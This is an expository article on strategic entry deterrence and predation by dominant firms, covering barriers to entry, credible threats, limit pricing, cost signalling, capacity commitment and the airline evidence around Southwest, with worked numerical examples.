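# Strategic entry deterrence and predation by dominant incumbents

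## Incumbents, entrants and credible threats

Strategic entry deterrence is conduct by which an established firm discourages others from entering its market. Predation is conduct by which it drives out a rival that has already entered, or weakens it until it is no longer a serious competitor. In both cases the established firm gives up some profit now in the hope of gaining market power later, meaning the ability to hold price above the competitive level. *Strategic Business Behavior and Antitrust* (Holt and Scheffman, 1988) notes that talk of underpricing competitors to gain a monopoly predates the Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute of 1890. Economists still dispute how often a sensible firm would do this, and much of the dispute is about what a rival has reason to believe.

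The incumbent is the firm already in the market, and the entrant is a firm that is deciding whether to enter or has just done so. Usually the most important difference is that the incumbent has already paid its sunk costs, which are costs a firm cannot recover by leaving the market. The cost of a purpose-built factory is mostly sunk. Advertising is too, because a firm cannot "unadvertise and get the money back" (Ellison, 2022). The cost of a delivery van is hardly sunk, since its owner can sell it. Sunk costs differ from fixed costs, which stay the same whatever the firm produces but may stop when it closes. For example, rent on a monthly lease is fixed but barely sunk.

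An entrant will pay the sunk costs of entry only if it expects to earn them back. The incumbent has already paid its sunk costs and can't recover them, so they don't affect its later decisions. It may therefore keep producing at a price too low to attract an entrant.

### Barriers to entry

Economists have used two competing definitions of a barrier to entry for half a century. In *Barriers to New Competition*, Bain (1956) defined a barrier by its result, as an advantage that lets established sellers "persistently raise their prices above competitive levels without attracting new firms". George Stigler (1968) instead defined it as a cost of production that a firm seeking to enter must bear but firms already in the industry do not.

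Stigler's and Bain's definitions of a barrier to entry disagree about economies of scale. Schmalensee (2004), in *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry*, considers a market in which the quantity sold equals 1 minus the price, production costs nothing, and every firm must sink a sum to enter. Before sunk costs, a firm alone in this market earns 1/4, and two competing firms earn 1/9 each. Suppose every firm's sunk cost is 0.15. Stigler would find no barrier, because the entrant pays the same sunk cost as the incumbent did. Bain would find one, because an entrant's earnings of 1/9, about 0.11, would not cover its sunk cost, so no firm enters and the incumbent keeps charging the monopoly price. Schmalensee argues that the amount of entry depends only on the entrant's own sunk cost, not on how that cost compares with the incumbent's.

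The entrant stays out in this example because its entry cost of 0.15 is sunk. If it could recover that cost on leaving, it could enter, undercut the incumbent, take the profit and leave. In their 1982 theory of contestable markets, William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig argued that the threat of such hit-and-run entry can keep even a lone seller's price down to cost.

Courts have also disagreed about what counts as a barrier to entry. McAfee and Mialon (2004), in *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis*, contrast a 1984 case against AT&T, in which the court counted the need for a large capital outlay as an important barrier, with a 1986 insurance case, in which the court applied Stigler's definition and found no barriers. They have some sympathy with Stigler, since incumbents also had to sink money when they started. But they add that sunk costs combined with uncertainty can delay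 entry, and that buyers pay the high price in the meantime. Bain's definition is more useful for judging whether a dominant firm can keep its price up, and Schmalensee reports that antitrust practice has mostly followed it.

Bain also distinguished three situations an incumbent may face, which Ellison (2022) restates in modern terms in *Strategic Investment*. Under blockaded entry, entry costs are so high that the rival stays out even if the incumbent behaves as an ordinary monopolist. Under deterred entry, the rival would enter if the incumbent behaved that way, so the incumbent changes its behavior just enough to make entry unprofitable. Under accommodated entry, keeping the rival out is impossible or costs more than it is worth, so the incumbent prepares to share the market on the best terms it can get.

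Blockaded and deterred entry look the same from outside, because in both cases there is one seller and no newcomers. Hall explains in *Potential Competition, Limit Pricing, and Price Elevation from Exclusionary Conduct* why the difference matters for policy. Making entry a little easier forces the price even lower if the incumbent is already holding it down to deter a rival, but such a small change has no effect if entry is blockaded.

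### Three reasons for a low price

A limit price is a price below the monopoly price that an incumbent sets before entry to make entry look unprofitable. Predatory pricing gives up profit now and is profitable overall only because it makes a rival, usually one already in the market, leave, shrink or stay out. Ordinary competition can also ruin a rival, but the firm's price is then its most profitable one even if the rival survives.

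Suppose two firms sell the same product and buyers choose the cheaper one. One firm can make a unit for 30, the other for 40. The low-cost firm charges 39, takes every customer and earns 9 on each sale, and its rival closes. Neither firm has sacrificed anything. Now suppose both firms have a unit cost of 40 and one of them charges 39. It loses money on every unit, and the most obvious way for it to gain is for its rival to close. Someone who sees only the price of 39 and the closed rival cannot tell which case occurred. They would also need to know the firm's costs and the profit it could have earned at a different price, which nobody observes directly.

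Bagwell and Wolinsky (2002), in *Game Theory and Industrial Organization*, define predatory pricing loosely, as "abnormally" low prices meant to make competitors leave. They attribute this looseness to the difficulty of distinguishing predation from legitimate price competition. Holt and Scheffman defend hard competition more strongly, arguing that firms exist to beat their rivals and that much conduct that injures a rival makes the market work better.

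According to Holt and Scheffman, limit pricing and predation differ only in that a firm still outside the market has yet to pay the costs of entering, and the two strategies would be the same if none of those costs were sunk. In practice some always are, so a rival is harder to remove than to keep out. A firm stays out if it expects a price below its full cost, including sunk costs. Once it has entered, it will leave only if the price fails to cover the costs it can still avoid.

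### The entry game

In *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, Rasmusen (2005) uses a very simple game to examine whether an incumbent can keep a rival out just by threatening a price war. The entrant moves first and either enters, at a cost of 10, or stays out. If it enters, the incumbent either accommodates it or fights by cutting the price drastically. The market yields a profit of 300 at the monopoly price, 100 if the two firms share it, and nothing in a price war.

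| Entrant's move | Incumbent's reply | Entrant's payoff | Incumbent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | None needed | 0 | 300 |
| Enter | Accommodate | 40 | 50 |
| Enter | Fight | −10 | 0 |

Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, starting with the last move and working back. The incumbent moves last. Once the entrant is in, the incumbent gets 50 from accommodating and 0 from fighting, so it accommodates. The entrant can predict this, so it expects 40 from entering and 0 from staying out, and it enters. The incumbent would much prefer to keep its 300 and may have threatened to fight for it, but after entry, carrying out the threat would leave it 50 worse off than accommodating.

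Nash equilibrium, an older test, does not rule out the threat. A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only its own plan. "Stay out" paired with "fight if the entrant comes in" meets this definition. Given the threat, the entrant prefers 0 to −10, and if the entrant stays out, the incumbent loses nothing by planning to fight because it never has to. As van Damme (1990) explains in *Signaling and Forward Induction in a Market Entry Context*, the flaw is that Nash's condition requires sensible behavior only along the path that play actually takes, so it allows even foolish plans for events that never happen.

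Reinhard Selten closed the gap in 1965 with the concept of subgame perfection. A subgame is the part of a game that remains from some point onward, provided that the player who moves at that point knows what has happened so far. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' plans form a Nash equilibrium in the whole game and in every subgame, including subgames that play never reaches. In Rasmusen's game, the part after entry is a subgame in which "fight" is not the incumbent's best choice, so the threat fails. A threat is credible if the player who made it would find it worthwhile to carry out when the time came. Hall calls this standard "on-the-spot rationality".

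Entrants can make empty threats too. In van Damme's version, two firms are considering a market with room for only one, and the firm that decides second threatens to enter whatever the first does. If the first firm believed this, it would stay out. But the second firm would lose money by following the first into the market, so the first firm enters and has the market to itself.

Size alone does not make an incumbent's threat credible. Holt and Scheffman give an example in which an incumbent faces an entrant that can make only one unit, and both have a running cost of $4 a unit. The incumbent threatens to hold the price at $5 if the entrant comes in. To do so, it would have to sell one and a half units at a margin of $1, earning $1.50. If it sold one unit instead, the price would settle at $6 and it would earn $2. The entrant can work out in advance that the incumbent would make more by accommodating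 it.

All this assumes that the entrant is sure of the incumbent's payoffs and rationality. Rosenthal proposed in 1981 that players should assign a probability to every later choice and reason backward from there. In Rasmusen's game, an entrant that puts the chance of a fight at p expects 40(1 − p) − 10p, or 40 − 50p, so it stays out only if it thinks a fight is more than 80 percent likely. That threshold is high for a single encounter with an unfamiliar incumbent, but an incumbent that faces a series of entrants might fight early ones in the hope of raising later ones' estimates of p. Selten's chain-store game models this situation.

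The incumbent can also make its threat credible by changing its own payoffs, or limiting its own choices, before the entrant decides. Rasmusen observes that an incumbent able to commit itself to fighting would never have to fight. An announcement doesn't commit the incumbent, because it leaves the payoffs in the table unchanged.

### A market in numbers

A slightly richer example puts figures on what entry costs an incumbent and what commitment is worth. It uses a standard model, found in lecture notes such as *Oligopoly* (2019), in which products are identical and the price falls as total output rises. Here the price is 100 minus total output, and each unit costs 40 to make, of which 30 pays for capacity (the plant needed to make it) and 10 is running cost. Firms choose how much to produce, and the market sets the price. Real firms usually choose prices, but Bagwell and Wolinsky suggest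 treating competition in quantities as competition in investment, with pricing to follow. That interpretation suits markets where capacity is the expensive part.

A monopolist that produces q units sells each at a price of 100 − q and has a unit cost of 40, so its profit is q(60 − q). Profit is highest at an output of 30, where the price is 70 and the profit is 900.

When two firms choose their output at the same time, each must take the other's output into account. If the rival makes r units and the firm makes q, the margin on each unit is 60 − r − q, and the firm's best output is (60 − r)/2. Both firms are producing their best output only when each makes 20 units. The price is then 60, the margin is 20, and each firm earns 20 × 20 = 400. Economists call this the Cournot outcome.

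Now suppose the incumbent chooses its output first, and the entrant can see this choice and the incumbent cannot undo it. This is the Stackelberg version of the game, which can be solved by backward induction. If the incumbent produces q, the entrant will produce (60 − q)/2, which leaves both firms a margin of (60 − q)/2 per unit. The incumbent's profit is then q(60 − q)/2, which is largest at q = 30. The entrant produces 15 and the price falls to 55.

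| | Monopoly | Both choose at once | Incumbent commits first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent's output | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Entrant's output | 0 | 20 | 15 |
| Price | 70 | 60 | 55 |
| Incumbent's profit | 900 | 400 | 450 |
| Entrant's profit | 0 | 400 | 225 |

These profits exclude the cost of entering the market. An entrant that must sink 300 to enter will do so if it expects a profit of 400 and stay out if it expects 225. So the incumbent would like every potential rival to believe that it will produce 30 whatever the rival does. Announcing this is not enough, because the incumbent's best response to an entrant producing 15 is to produce 22.5, which earns about 506, compared with 450 from producing 30. If the incumbent is free to cut its output, it will, and an entrant that foresees this will produce more than 15. Both firms end up producing 20.

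Dixit (1979), in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, describes how an established firm's earlier decisions can shape "the prospective entrant's view of what will happen if he enters". According to Bagwell and Wolinsky, such a decision must be durable, and rivals must be able to see it before they choose. Hall points out that buying machinery would not be a durable decision if the incumbent could resell it next year at full price.

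The split of the unit cost into 30 and 10 matters for the same reason. A firm that has yet to build needs a price of at least 40. At any price above 10, a firm that already has a plant, which is worthless to anyone else, does better to run it than to leave it idle. A price of 39 might therefore come from a predator, or from a firm that built too much capacity and is recovering what it can.

A market is an optimizer in the sense that it selects actions by how well they score on some measure. Firms that make money grow, firms that lose it close, and profitable conduct spreads without anybody planning it. This process is usually considered benign because high prices attract rivals, who bring them down. McAfee and Mialon observe that even a firm with a large market share cannot earn monopoly profits if enough others could quickly start making the same thing. That argument depends on rivals being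 able to enter the market and stay in it. In the market above, entry lowers the price from 70 to 60 and costs the incumbent 500 per period, while the entrant gains at most 400, so the incumbent has more to lose from competition than the entrant has to gain. If the incumbent can keep the rival out for less than 500 per period, selection by profit will favor exclusion as readily as it favors a better product.

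## Limit pricing: keeping rivals out with a low price

Limit pricing, the oldest theory of entry deterrence, depends on what an entrant expects. According to Hall, the earliest writers on the subject supposed that an entrant would use the incumbent's current price to judge the price after entry. Joe Bain formalized the idea in 1949. In the version that Paolo Sylos-Labini and Franco Modigliani developed in the late 1950s, the entrant expects the incumbent to keep its output unchanged, so any output the entrant adds will push the price down. An incumbent facing such an entrant can make entry unprofitable by producing a lot, and so charging a low price, before anyone enters.

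### Working out the limit price

In the market described earlier, the price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 40. Suppose an entrant must sink 144 to enter and has one period to earn it back. If the incumbent produces q and the entrant expects it to keep doing so, the entrant's best output is (60 − q)/2, and its profit before the entry cost is the square of that number. The entrant breaks even when (60 − q)/2 is 12, so q is 36. At that output, the price is 64 and the incumbent earns 36 × 24 = 864, only 36 less than a monopolist facing no threat of entry.

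The entrant does not expect to sell at 64, because its own 12 units would bring the price down to 52. Its average cost would also be 52, made up of the unit cost of 40 and another 12 per unit to cover the entry cost. Because entry would earn no profit, the incumbent can charge 24 more than its unit cost and still keep out an equally efficient rival. The smaller the entry cost, the lower the price the incumbent has to set.

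| Entry cost | Limit output | Limit price | Incumbent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 225 | 30 | 70 | 900 |
| 196 | 32 | 68 | 896 |
| 144 | 36 | 64 | 864 |
| 25 | 50 | 50 | 500 |
| 16 | 52 | 48 | 416 |

Bain's three situations all appear in these figures. If entry costs 225 or more, the ordinary monopoly output is enough to keep the rival out, so entry is blockaded. If it costs between about 19 and 225, the incumbent deters entry. If it costs less than about 19, the incumbent accommodates the rival, because deterrence would earn it less than the 450 it could get by committing to an output of 30 and letting the rival in.

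### Why the entrant should not believe it

Limit pricing works here only if the entrant expects the incumbent to keep its output at 36 after entry. Suppose the rival ignores the limit price, pays the 144 and produces 12 units. If the incumbent keeps its output at 36, it earns 432. If it cuts its output to 24, the price returns to 64 and it earns 576. As in the earlier example, the entrant foresees that both firms will end up producing 20, so it enters, expecting to earn 400 − 144 = 256. The incumbent has given up 36 in profit without deterring entry and would have done better to charge 70 until the rival arrived.

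Bagwell and Wolinsky state the objection in general terms. If demand and costs after entry don't depend on the price before entry, neither does the entrant's expected profit, so a rational entrant will ignore that price. James Friedman added in 1979 that a credible threat to cut the price after entry could deter a rival just as well as a low price beforehand, and would cost the incumbent less, because it could charge the monopoly price until then. On this argument, the incumbent gains nothing from a low price before entry, whether or not its threat to cut the price later is credible.

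Limit pricing can therefore work only if today's price affects the profit an entrant expects to earn later. Investment in capacity can deter entry by making the threat of high output credible, but the low price is then a by-product. The price itself can deter entry by changing the market the entrant will face or what the entrant believes about that market.

### Low prices that build a customer base

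Hall develops the first possibility for products that are costly to switch away from or more useful when many people have them. Every copy sold cheaply today creates a user whom a later entrant must win over with a lower price or a better product. The incumbent can't undo this, so the entrant has good reason to take it into account.

Hall applies the idea to Microsoft, using a model built with Jimmy Royer and Marc Van Audenrode. The rival in the model launches both an operating system and an office suite, because either one alone would be at a disadvantage. The model covers about twenty years and is solved backward from the end. Without any threat of entry, Microsoft's best combined price for Windows and Office in the model is $354. The actual price in 2002 was $143, at which a rival could expect revenue with a present value of $38 billion. Hall judges this to be roughly what it would cost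 to develop, market and support a full competitor, and concludes that Microsoft was holding its price down to keep a rival out.

The conclusion depends on a narrow margin. In the model, Microsoft's revenue is worth $153 billion if it deters entry and $148 billion if it accommodates entry, a difference of about 3 percent. Both figures are based on guesses about how software buyers will behave for two decades, so a modest error could reverse the ranking. The large gap between $354 and $143 is harder to dismiss, but it also comes from the model's estimate of demand, since nobody has observed Microsoft without potential competitors.

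In the same model, each additional $100 million of entry cost lets Microsoft charge about $2 more per computer without attracting a rival. An incumbent that can raise the cost of entry, for instance through restrictive contracts with computer makers, therefore has less need to keep its price low, and buyers pay more even if no rival ever tries to enter.

### A low price as a signal of low cost

In *Limit Pricing and Entry under Incomplete Information* (1982), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts gave another explanation of how a low price can deter entry. In their model, the entrant doesn't know the incumbent's costs. It would lose money against a low-cost incumbent and make money against a high-cost one, so it tries to infer the costs from the price. A low price can therefore signal low costs, even if the entrant doesn't believe the incumbent will keep the price low after entry.

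We can adapt the numerical market to show this. Suppose the incumbent's unit cost is either 20 or 40, and only the incumbent knows which. The entrant's unit cost is 40, and entry costs 300. In the first period, the incumbent is alone and sets a price. The entrant sees the price and decides whether to enter for the second period. If it enters, it learns the incumbent's cost, and the two firms then choose outputs at the same time. Profits in the two periods count equally.

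| | Incumbent's cost is 20 | Incumbent's cost is 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly price | 60 | 70 |
| Monopoly profit per period | 1,600 | 900 |
| Incumbent's profit after entry | 1,111 | 400 |
| Incumbent's gain from keeping the rival out | 489 | 500 |
| Entrant's profit, less the entry cost | −122 | 100 |

If the entrant knew the incumbent's cost, it would enter against the high-cost firm and stay away from the low-cost one, so the low-cost firm could charge its monopoly price of 60 in both periods. But if the entrant doesn't know and takes a price of 60 as proof of low cost, a high-cost firm will want to charge 60 too, because this costs it 100 in the first period and saves it 500 in the second.

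A low-cost firm that wants to be recognized must therefore charge a price that a high-cost firm would not find worth copying. The high-cost firm will give up at most 500 of its 900 first-period profit, leaving it with 400. It earns that amount at a price of about 47.6, where it makes 7.6 on each of 52.4 units. At any lower price, imitation costs it more than deterrence is worth. At 47.6, the low-cost firm gives up much less profit because each additional unit costs it only 20 to make. Its first-period profit falls from 1,600 to about 1,447, so it sacrifices 153 to protect 489.

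This gives a separating equilibrium, in which the two types of incumbent charge different prices and so reveal their costs. The low-cost firm charges about 47.6 and the rival stays out. The high-cost firm charges 70, since a lower price would gain it nothing, and the rival enters. The low-cost firm would go as low as 37.9 if necessary to keep the rival out. But game theorists usually require the rival to reason that only a low-cost firm could gain from a price just under 47.6, so a price at that level is enough to convince it. Bagwell and Wolinsky's general proof assumes that the low-cost firm loses more from entry than the high-cost firm does. In this example it loses slightly less, 489 against 500, but the result still holds because charging the low price costs it much less than it would cost the high-cost firm.

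In the separating equilibrium, the low-cost incumbent cuts its price because of the threat of entry, yet the cut deters nobody who would have entered with full information. The incumbent gives up 153 in profit to avoid being mistaken for a high-cost firm. If it went back to charging 60, the entrant might make that mistake and enter.

In a pooling equilibrium both types charge the same price, say 60, so the entrant learns nothing from it. If the entrant initially puts the chance of low cost at b, it expects to earn 100(1 − b) − 122b from entering, which is zero or less when b is at least 0.45. It then stays out, even though it would make a profit of 100 if the incumbent's cost were 40. The limit price deters entry, as Bain thought, but only the high-cost firm is charging less than its monopoly price. An outsider who sees a price of 60 and no entry can't tell whether the incumbent is efficient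 or inefficient.

When b is below 0.45, pooling fails because the entrant would come in anyway, so each type would charge its own monopoly price. When b is higher, both kinds of equilibrium are possible, and the theory alone doesn't determine which will occur. Both types of incumbent would prefer to pool at 60. Over the two periods, pooling earns the low-cost firm 3,200 instead of 3,047 and the high-cost firm 1,700 instead of 1,300.

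### Who gains from the low price

Buyers benefit in the separating equilibrium. If the incumbent has low costs, they pay 47.6 instead of 60 in the first period, and they lose no competition later. In the example they gain about 571 and the incumbent loses 153, so a regulator that forbade the price cut would make things worse.

Pooling is harder to judge. If the incumbent has high costs, buyers pay 60 instead of 70 in the first period, but 70 instead of 60 in the second because the rival that would have lowered the price stays out. They gain 350 in the first period and lose 350 in the second. The incumbent gains 400 and the entrant loses 100, so the total rises by 300, mostly because nobody spends 300 on building a second business in a market that one firm already serves.

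That result depends on how long the market lasts after entry. Suppose the second stage is ten times as long and the entry cost is 2,000. An entrant that is at least 90 percent sure the incumbent has low costs will still stay out. If it is wrong, buyers gain 350 at the start and lose 3,500 afterwards, and the total for buyers and both firms falls by 250. Antitrust authorities should worry about limit pricing when a brief low price is followed by a long monopoly.

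### When the signal fails or reverses

The signalling theory works best for a single dominant firm. In *Oligopoly Limit Pricing*, Kyle Bagwell and Garey Ramey (1991) let several incumbents share knowledge of the industry's costs while the entrant observes all their prices. They found that the incumbents could not coordinate a deception, and that there was an equilibrium in which prices before entry were not distorted. Each firm's price provides a check on the others'. If costs are high and one firm alone charges a low price, the other firms' prices reveal the high costs. If costs are low, no firm needs to cut its price to prove it, because its competitors' prices already do so. Bagwell and Ramey then add a requirement they call unprejudiced beliefs. Roughly, when the entrant sees an unexpected set of prices, it must suppose that as few firms as possible have departed from their plans. With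 that requirement, the undistorted outcome is the only separating equilibrium left.

Joseph Harrington found in 1986 that a high price can also deter entry. If the entrant's costs are likely to resemble the incumbent's, evidence that the incumbent has high costs suggests that the entrant would too. A high-cost incumbent may then charge more than its monopoly price to signal those high costs. A low price is therefore a sensible signal only where a newcomer would not share the incumbent's low costs.

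Bagwell and Wolinsky cite Vrinda Kadiyali's work on the American market for photographic film, where Kodak's low prices and heavy advertising were consistent with an effort to deter Fuji. But they doubt that anyone can easily separate signalling from other explanations, since costs that rivals can't see are often hidden from economists too.

### Airlines threatened by Southwest

A test of limit pricing needs cases in which the threat of entry rises at a known time and entry comes later, if at all. Goolsbee and Syverson (2005), in *How do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?*, found such cases in the expansion of Southwest Airlines, a low-cost US carrier. When Southwest began flying from an airport, the threat of entry rose on routes between that airport and others it already served. Once Southwest served both ends of a route, the chance that it would start flying the route in a given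 quarter was 18.5 percent, about 70 times the chance on other routes.

Goolsbee and Syverson found 704 routes that Southwest had threatened in this way, using a 10 percent sample of domestic tickets from 1993 to 2004. Southwest had entered 533 of them by the end of the period. They compared each established airline's fares on a route around the time of the threat with its fares there two to three years earlier. Fares were 17 percent lower by the time Southwest was operating at both ends of the route, and 29 percent lower some time after it entered. More than half of the fall came before Southwest started flying the route. If incumbents gained nothing by cutting prices before they had to, fares should not have moved until then.

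Falling costs at the airports don't seem to explain this. When Goolsbee and Syverson controlled for the same airlines' fares on other routes from the same airports, fares still fell 15 percent at the time of the threat. Fares also did not fall on routes to neighboring airports. A threat to a route from Chicago's Midway airport, for example, did not lead to cheaper tickets from O'Hare.

Goolsbee and Syverson's evidence on motive is much weaker. On 223 other routes, Southwest started flying as soon as it arrived at the second airport, usually after announcing its plans, so deterrence was hardly possible. Fares on those routes showed no significant fall before entry, as one would expect if the cuts elsewhere were meant to deter entry. But the estimates were too imprecise to rule out equally large cuts on both sets of routes. The airlines may also have expected to share the market and cut fares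 to keep regular customers loyal before Southwest came. An earlier draft of the study found larger cuts on routes with more business travelers, who use loyalty programs most, which fits the second explanation well.

Sweeting, Roberts and Gedge (2020), in *A Model of Dynamic Limit Pricing*, argue that signalling can account for the size of the cuts. In their model, the incumbent must repeatedly signal any information that bears on the entrant's likely profit, and this repetition leads to large price changes. The numerical example suggests one reason: when a longer monopoly is at stake, a high-cost firm has more to gain from deterrence, so a low-cost firm must cut its price further to set itself apart. If the second period and the entry cost are both doubled, the high-cost firm has 1,000 to gain, and the low-cost firm must charge 38.4 instead of 47.6. With figures chosen to fit the airline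 industry, the model predicts a pattern of price changes across markets similar to the one in the data. This is better support than a single average would be, because a deterrent price cut should be most worthwhile where entry is neither very unlikely nor certain. But it shows only that signalling could produce these fares, and a model of customer loyalty might also produce them.

Later data make the basic finding less secure. Lawford (2025), in *Network Effects and Incumbent Response to Entry Threats*, repeated the analysis for 1999 to 2022. Fares fell by 6 to 8 percent in the two quarters after Southwest established itself at both ends of a route, and by 16 to 18 percent once it began flying the route. The fall before entry is not statistically significant when the calculation allows for correlation between quarters in an airline's fares on a route. The number of seats was 30 percent higher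 when the threat began and 43 percent higher on entry, and started rising up to six quarters before the threat. Goolsbee and Syverson had found no significant change in seats, and Lawford interprets the difference as a shift in strategy from price to capacity.

Both studies have limitations. Lawford's sample has only 78 threatened routes, and nearly 60 percent of them came from Southwest's arrival at Denver and Atlanta. Goolsbee and Syverson's sample is much larger, but Lawford points out that fares in it had already fallen by 13 percent in the two years before the threat formally began. Goolsbee and Syverson attribute early cuts to advance knowledge, since Southwest typically announced a new airport about six months ahead and had to negotiate for gates before that. This explains the cuts in the last few quarters before the threat better than it explains the earlier ones. Southwest may instead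 have chosen routes where fares were falling anyway, although Lawford thinks it likely that incumbents did anticipate the threat.

Other studies that Lawford reviews also disagree. Daraban and Fournier (2008) found fares 4 to 6 percent lower in the year before Southwest entered, while Ethiraj and Zhou (2019) found no price response before entry but a large increase in seats by the full-service airlines. Together, the studies provide good evidence that airlines respond to Southwest before it arrives, but they don't settle whether airlines do so by cutting fares.

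One of Lawford's examples shows how hard it is to tell which theory fits a route. United and Frontier were flying between Denver and Orange County, California, when Southwest came to Denver in 2006, and both airlines' fares fell during the two and a half years before Southwest entered the route. Bagwell and Ramey's result gives little reason to expect a signalling discount when there are two informed incumbents. United's fares had also dropped substantially in the years after 1999, when it had no competitor on the route and faced no threat of entry.

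### Limit pricing in the laboratory

Experimenters, unlike economists studying airlines, can set the incumbent's costs and see who conceals them. David Cooper, Susan Garvin and John Kagel did this in *Signalling and Adaptive Learning in an Entry Limit Pricing Game* (1997). Volunteers played a simplified version of Milgrom and Roberts's game many times for money. Incumbents learned whether their costs were high or low and then chose an output, with a high output standing for a low price. Entrants saw the output but not the costs, and decided whether to enter.

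The players did not begin at either equilibrium. Incumbents at first mostly chose the output that would have been best with no threat of entry, which revealed their costs. Entrants learned to come in when output was low, and high-cost incumbents responded by imitating low-cost ones. In sessions where an entrant that did not know the incumbent's costs would lose money on average, imitation worked and play settled into pooling. Where such an entrant would make money on average, entrants came in against both the imitators and the real low-cost firms, until the low-cost incumbents learned to raise their output to a level that high-cost incumbents would not match.

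## Capacity commitment: making a threat credible by investing first

A low price can signal low costs only if the incumbent knows something the entrant does not. If both firms are fully informed, the incumbent can instead deter entry by building a factory, which will still be there after a rival arrives. Spence (1977), in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing*, argued that established firms deter entry by holding enough capacity to make a newcomer unprofitable. They need not use all of it before a rival enters. Capacity deters entry partly because the investment is irreversible.

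In the market described earlier, the price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 40, of which 30 is for capacity and 10 is for running it. If entry costs 25, the incumbent must threaten to produce 50 to leave an entrant with no profit. In the older limit-pricing theory, it produces all 50 from the start, at a price of 50 and a profit of 500. In Spence's version, it builds capacity for 50 but runs only 45 units, the most profitable output once the plant is a sunk cost. The price is 55 and the profit 525. Buyers pay more than the limit price, and the industry bears the cost of five units of unused capacity.

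This works only if the entrant believes that the incumbent would run all 50 units after entry. Dixit showed in 1980 that the entrant should not believe this. If the incumbent did produce 50, the entrant's best output would be 5, but the incumbent's best reply to 5 is 42.5. When each firm produces its best reply to the other, the incumbent makes 40 units and the entrant makes 10. The entrant then earns 100, four times its entry cost. A rival's output lowers the price, so a unit not worth running when the incumbent was alone is even less worth running after entry. Capacity can therefore deter an entrant only if the incumbent would use it after entry.

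### How sunk capacity changes the incumbent's costs

*Entry Deterrence and Predation*, a set of lecture notes from the Athens University of Economics and Business, presents Dixit's model in three stages. The incumbent installs capacity, the rival sees it and decides whether to enter, and then the firms choose their outputs. The incumbent can add capacity after entry but cannot reduce it.

Before the incumbent builds capacity, each unit costs it 40. Afterwards, a unit within its capacity costs only 10, because it has already spent the other 30 whether or not it runs the plant. A unit beyond its capacity still costs 40. The entrant has built nothing, so every unit costs it 40.

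Suppose entry costs 144 and the incumbent has capacity for 36 units. An entrant that expects the incumbent to produce 36 will produce 12, and the price will be 52. The incumbent's last unit then adds about 16 to its revenue, since it sells for 52 but lowers the price of each of the others by 1. Running that unit costs 10, so the incumbent does not cut back. A unit beyond its capacity would cost 40, so it does not expand. It therefore produces 36, and the entrant earns 144, just enough to cover the cost of entry. Without the sunk capacity, the incumbent would have saved 40 by dropping a unit that brought in 16, which is why the limit price alone was not a credible deterrent.

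The last unit adds less revenue as capacity grows. When the incumbent makes 40 units and the entrant makes 10, the incumbent's last unit adds 10 in revenue, just covering its running cost. The incumbent would leave any capacity beyond 40 idle after entry, so 40 is the largest output it can credibly threaten. If it had capacity for fewer than 20 units, it would build more once the entrant arrived. With capacity between 20 and 40, it would produce at full capacity.

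| Entry cost | Capacity needed to deter | Incumbent's best capacity | Outcome | Price | Incumbent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 28 | 30 | Blockaded | 70 | 900 |
| 225 | 30 | 30 | Blockaded | 70 | 900 |
| 144 | 36 | 36 | Deterred | 64 | 864 |
| 100 | 40 | 40 | Deterred | 60 | 800 |
| 64 | 44 | 30 | Accommodated | 55 | 450 |

If the entry cost is 144, the incumbent earns 864 by deterring the rival and at most 450 by letting it in. If the entry cost is 64, deterrence requires a credible threat to produce 44 units. The entrant knows that the incumbent would produce no more than 40, so it expects to earn 100 before the entry cost, and it enters. An incumbent that built capacity for 44 units anyway would earn 280, less than the 450 from accommodating entry, so it builds 30 and accommodates.

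When the entrant took the incumbent's output as fixed, deterrence was profitable at entry costs as low as about 19. Requiring the threat to be credible raises that minimum to 100. If the entry cost falls even slightly below 100, the incumbent's profit drops from 800 to 450 and the price from 60 to 55. An incumbent near the threshold therefore has a strong interest in anything that makes entry slightly more expensive, such as a license fee.

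The threat's credibility also depends on how much of the capacity cost is sunk. If the incumbent could sell unused plant for half of what it cost, running a unit would mean giving up 15 from the sale as well as paying 10. The largest credible output would then be 30, which is no more than a monopolist would produce anyway, so extra capacity would not deter entry. A plant with only one use is therefore a stronger commitment than an AI data center whose computing power other firms would rent.

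When entry costs 144, buyers pay 64 under deterrence, compared with 70 under a monopolist that faces no threat of entry. If a regulator capped the incumbent's capacity at 30, the rival would enter and the price would fall to 55. Buyers would gain about 365 and the entrant 81, while the incumbent would lose 414. The net gain would be only about 32 because the entrant has to spend 144 to enter.

These figures assume that the incumbent knows how much capacity it needs. Maskin (1999), in *Uncertainty and entry deterrence*, showed that uncertainty about demand or costs forces it to install more, which makes deterrence less attractive. Suppose the 100 in the demand formula is equally likely to be 90 or 110, and the firms learn which after the entry decision but before choosing outputs. Against a capacity of 36, the entrant now expects to earn 169 instead of 144, because it gains more from high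 demand than it loses from low demand. The incumbent needs a capacity of about 38.8 to keep it out, and its expected profit falls from 864 to about 823.

### When idle capacity deters after all

Dixit's case against idle capacity assumes that the incumbent wants to produce less when a rival is present. Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer (1985) showed in *Holding idle capacity to deter entry* that this assumption can fail. According to the Athens University of Economics and Business notes, it fails when the demand curve is so convex that a firm's best response to more output from its rival is to produce more itself.

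Suppose the price is 200 divided by the square root of total output, and running a unit costs 10. An incumbent alone would run 100 units and sell them at 20. If a rival added 10 units, the incumbent's best output would rise to nearly 108. The rival's output lowers the price by about 0.9, which makes an extra unit less attractive. But on this demand curve, each additional unit lowers the price by less as total output grows, so adding one more unit now loses the incumbent only about 8.7 in revenue on its other 100 units, down from 10. This saving is larger than the fall in price, so the incumbent expands. It could therefore leave seven units idle while it was alone and credibly threaten to run them after entry. This happens only if the incumbent has a large share of the market, more than two thirds in this example, so it is better seen as an exception than as a general defense of Spence.

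Idle capacity can also be useful when firms compete on price. In *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry*, Deneckere, Faith and colleagues (2000) modeled an incumbent and an entrant that install capacity one after the other and then set prices. Neither can quickly add capacity in response to the other, and the incumbent may hold idle capacity when it deters entry.

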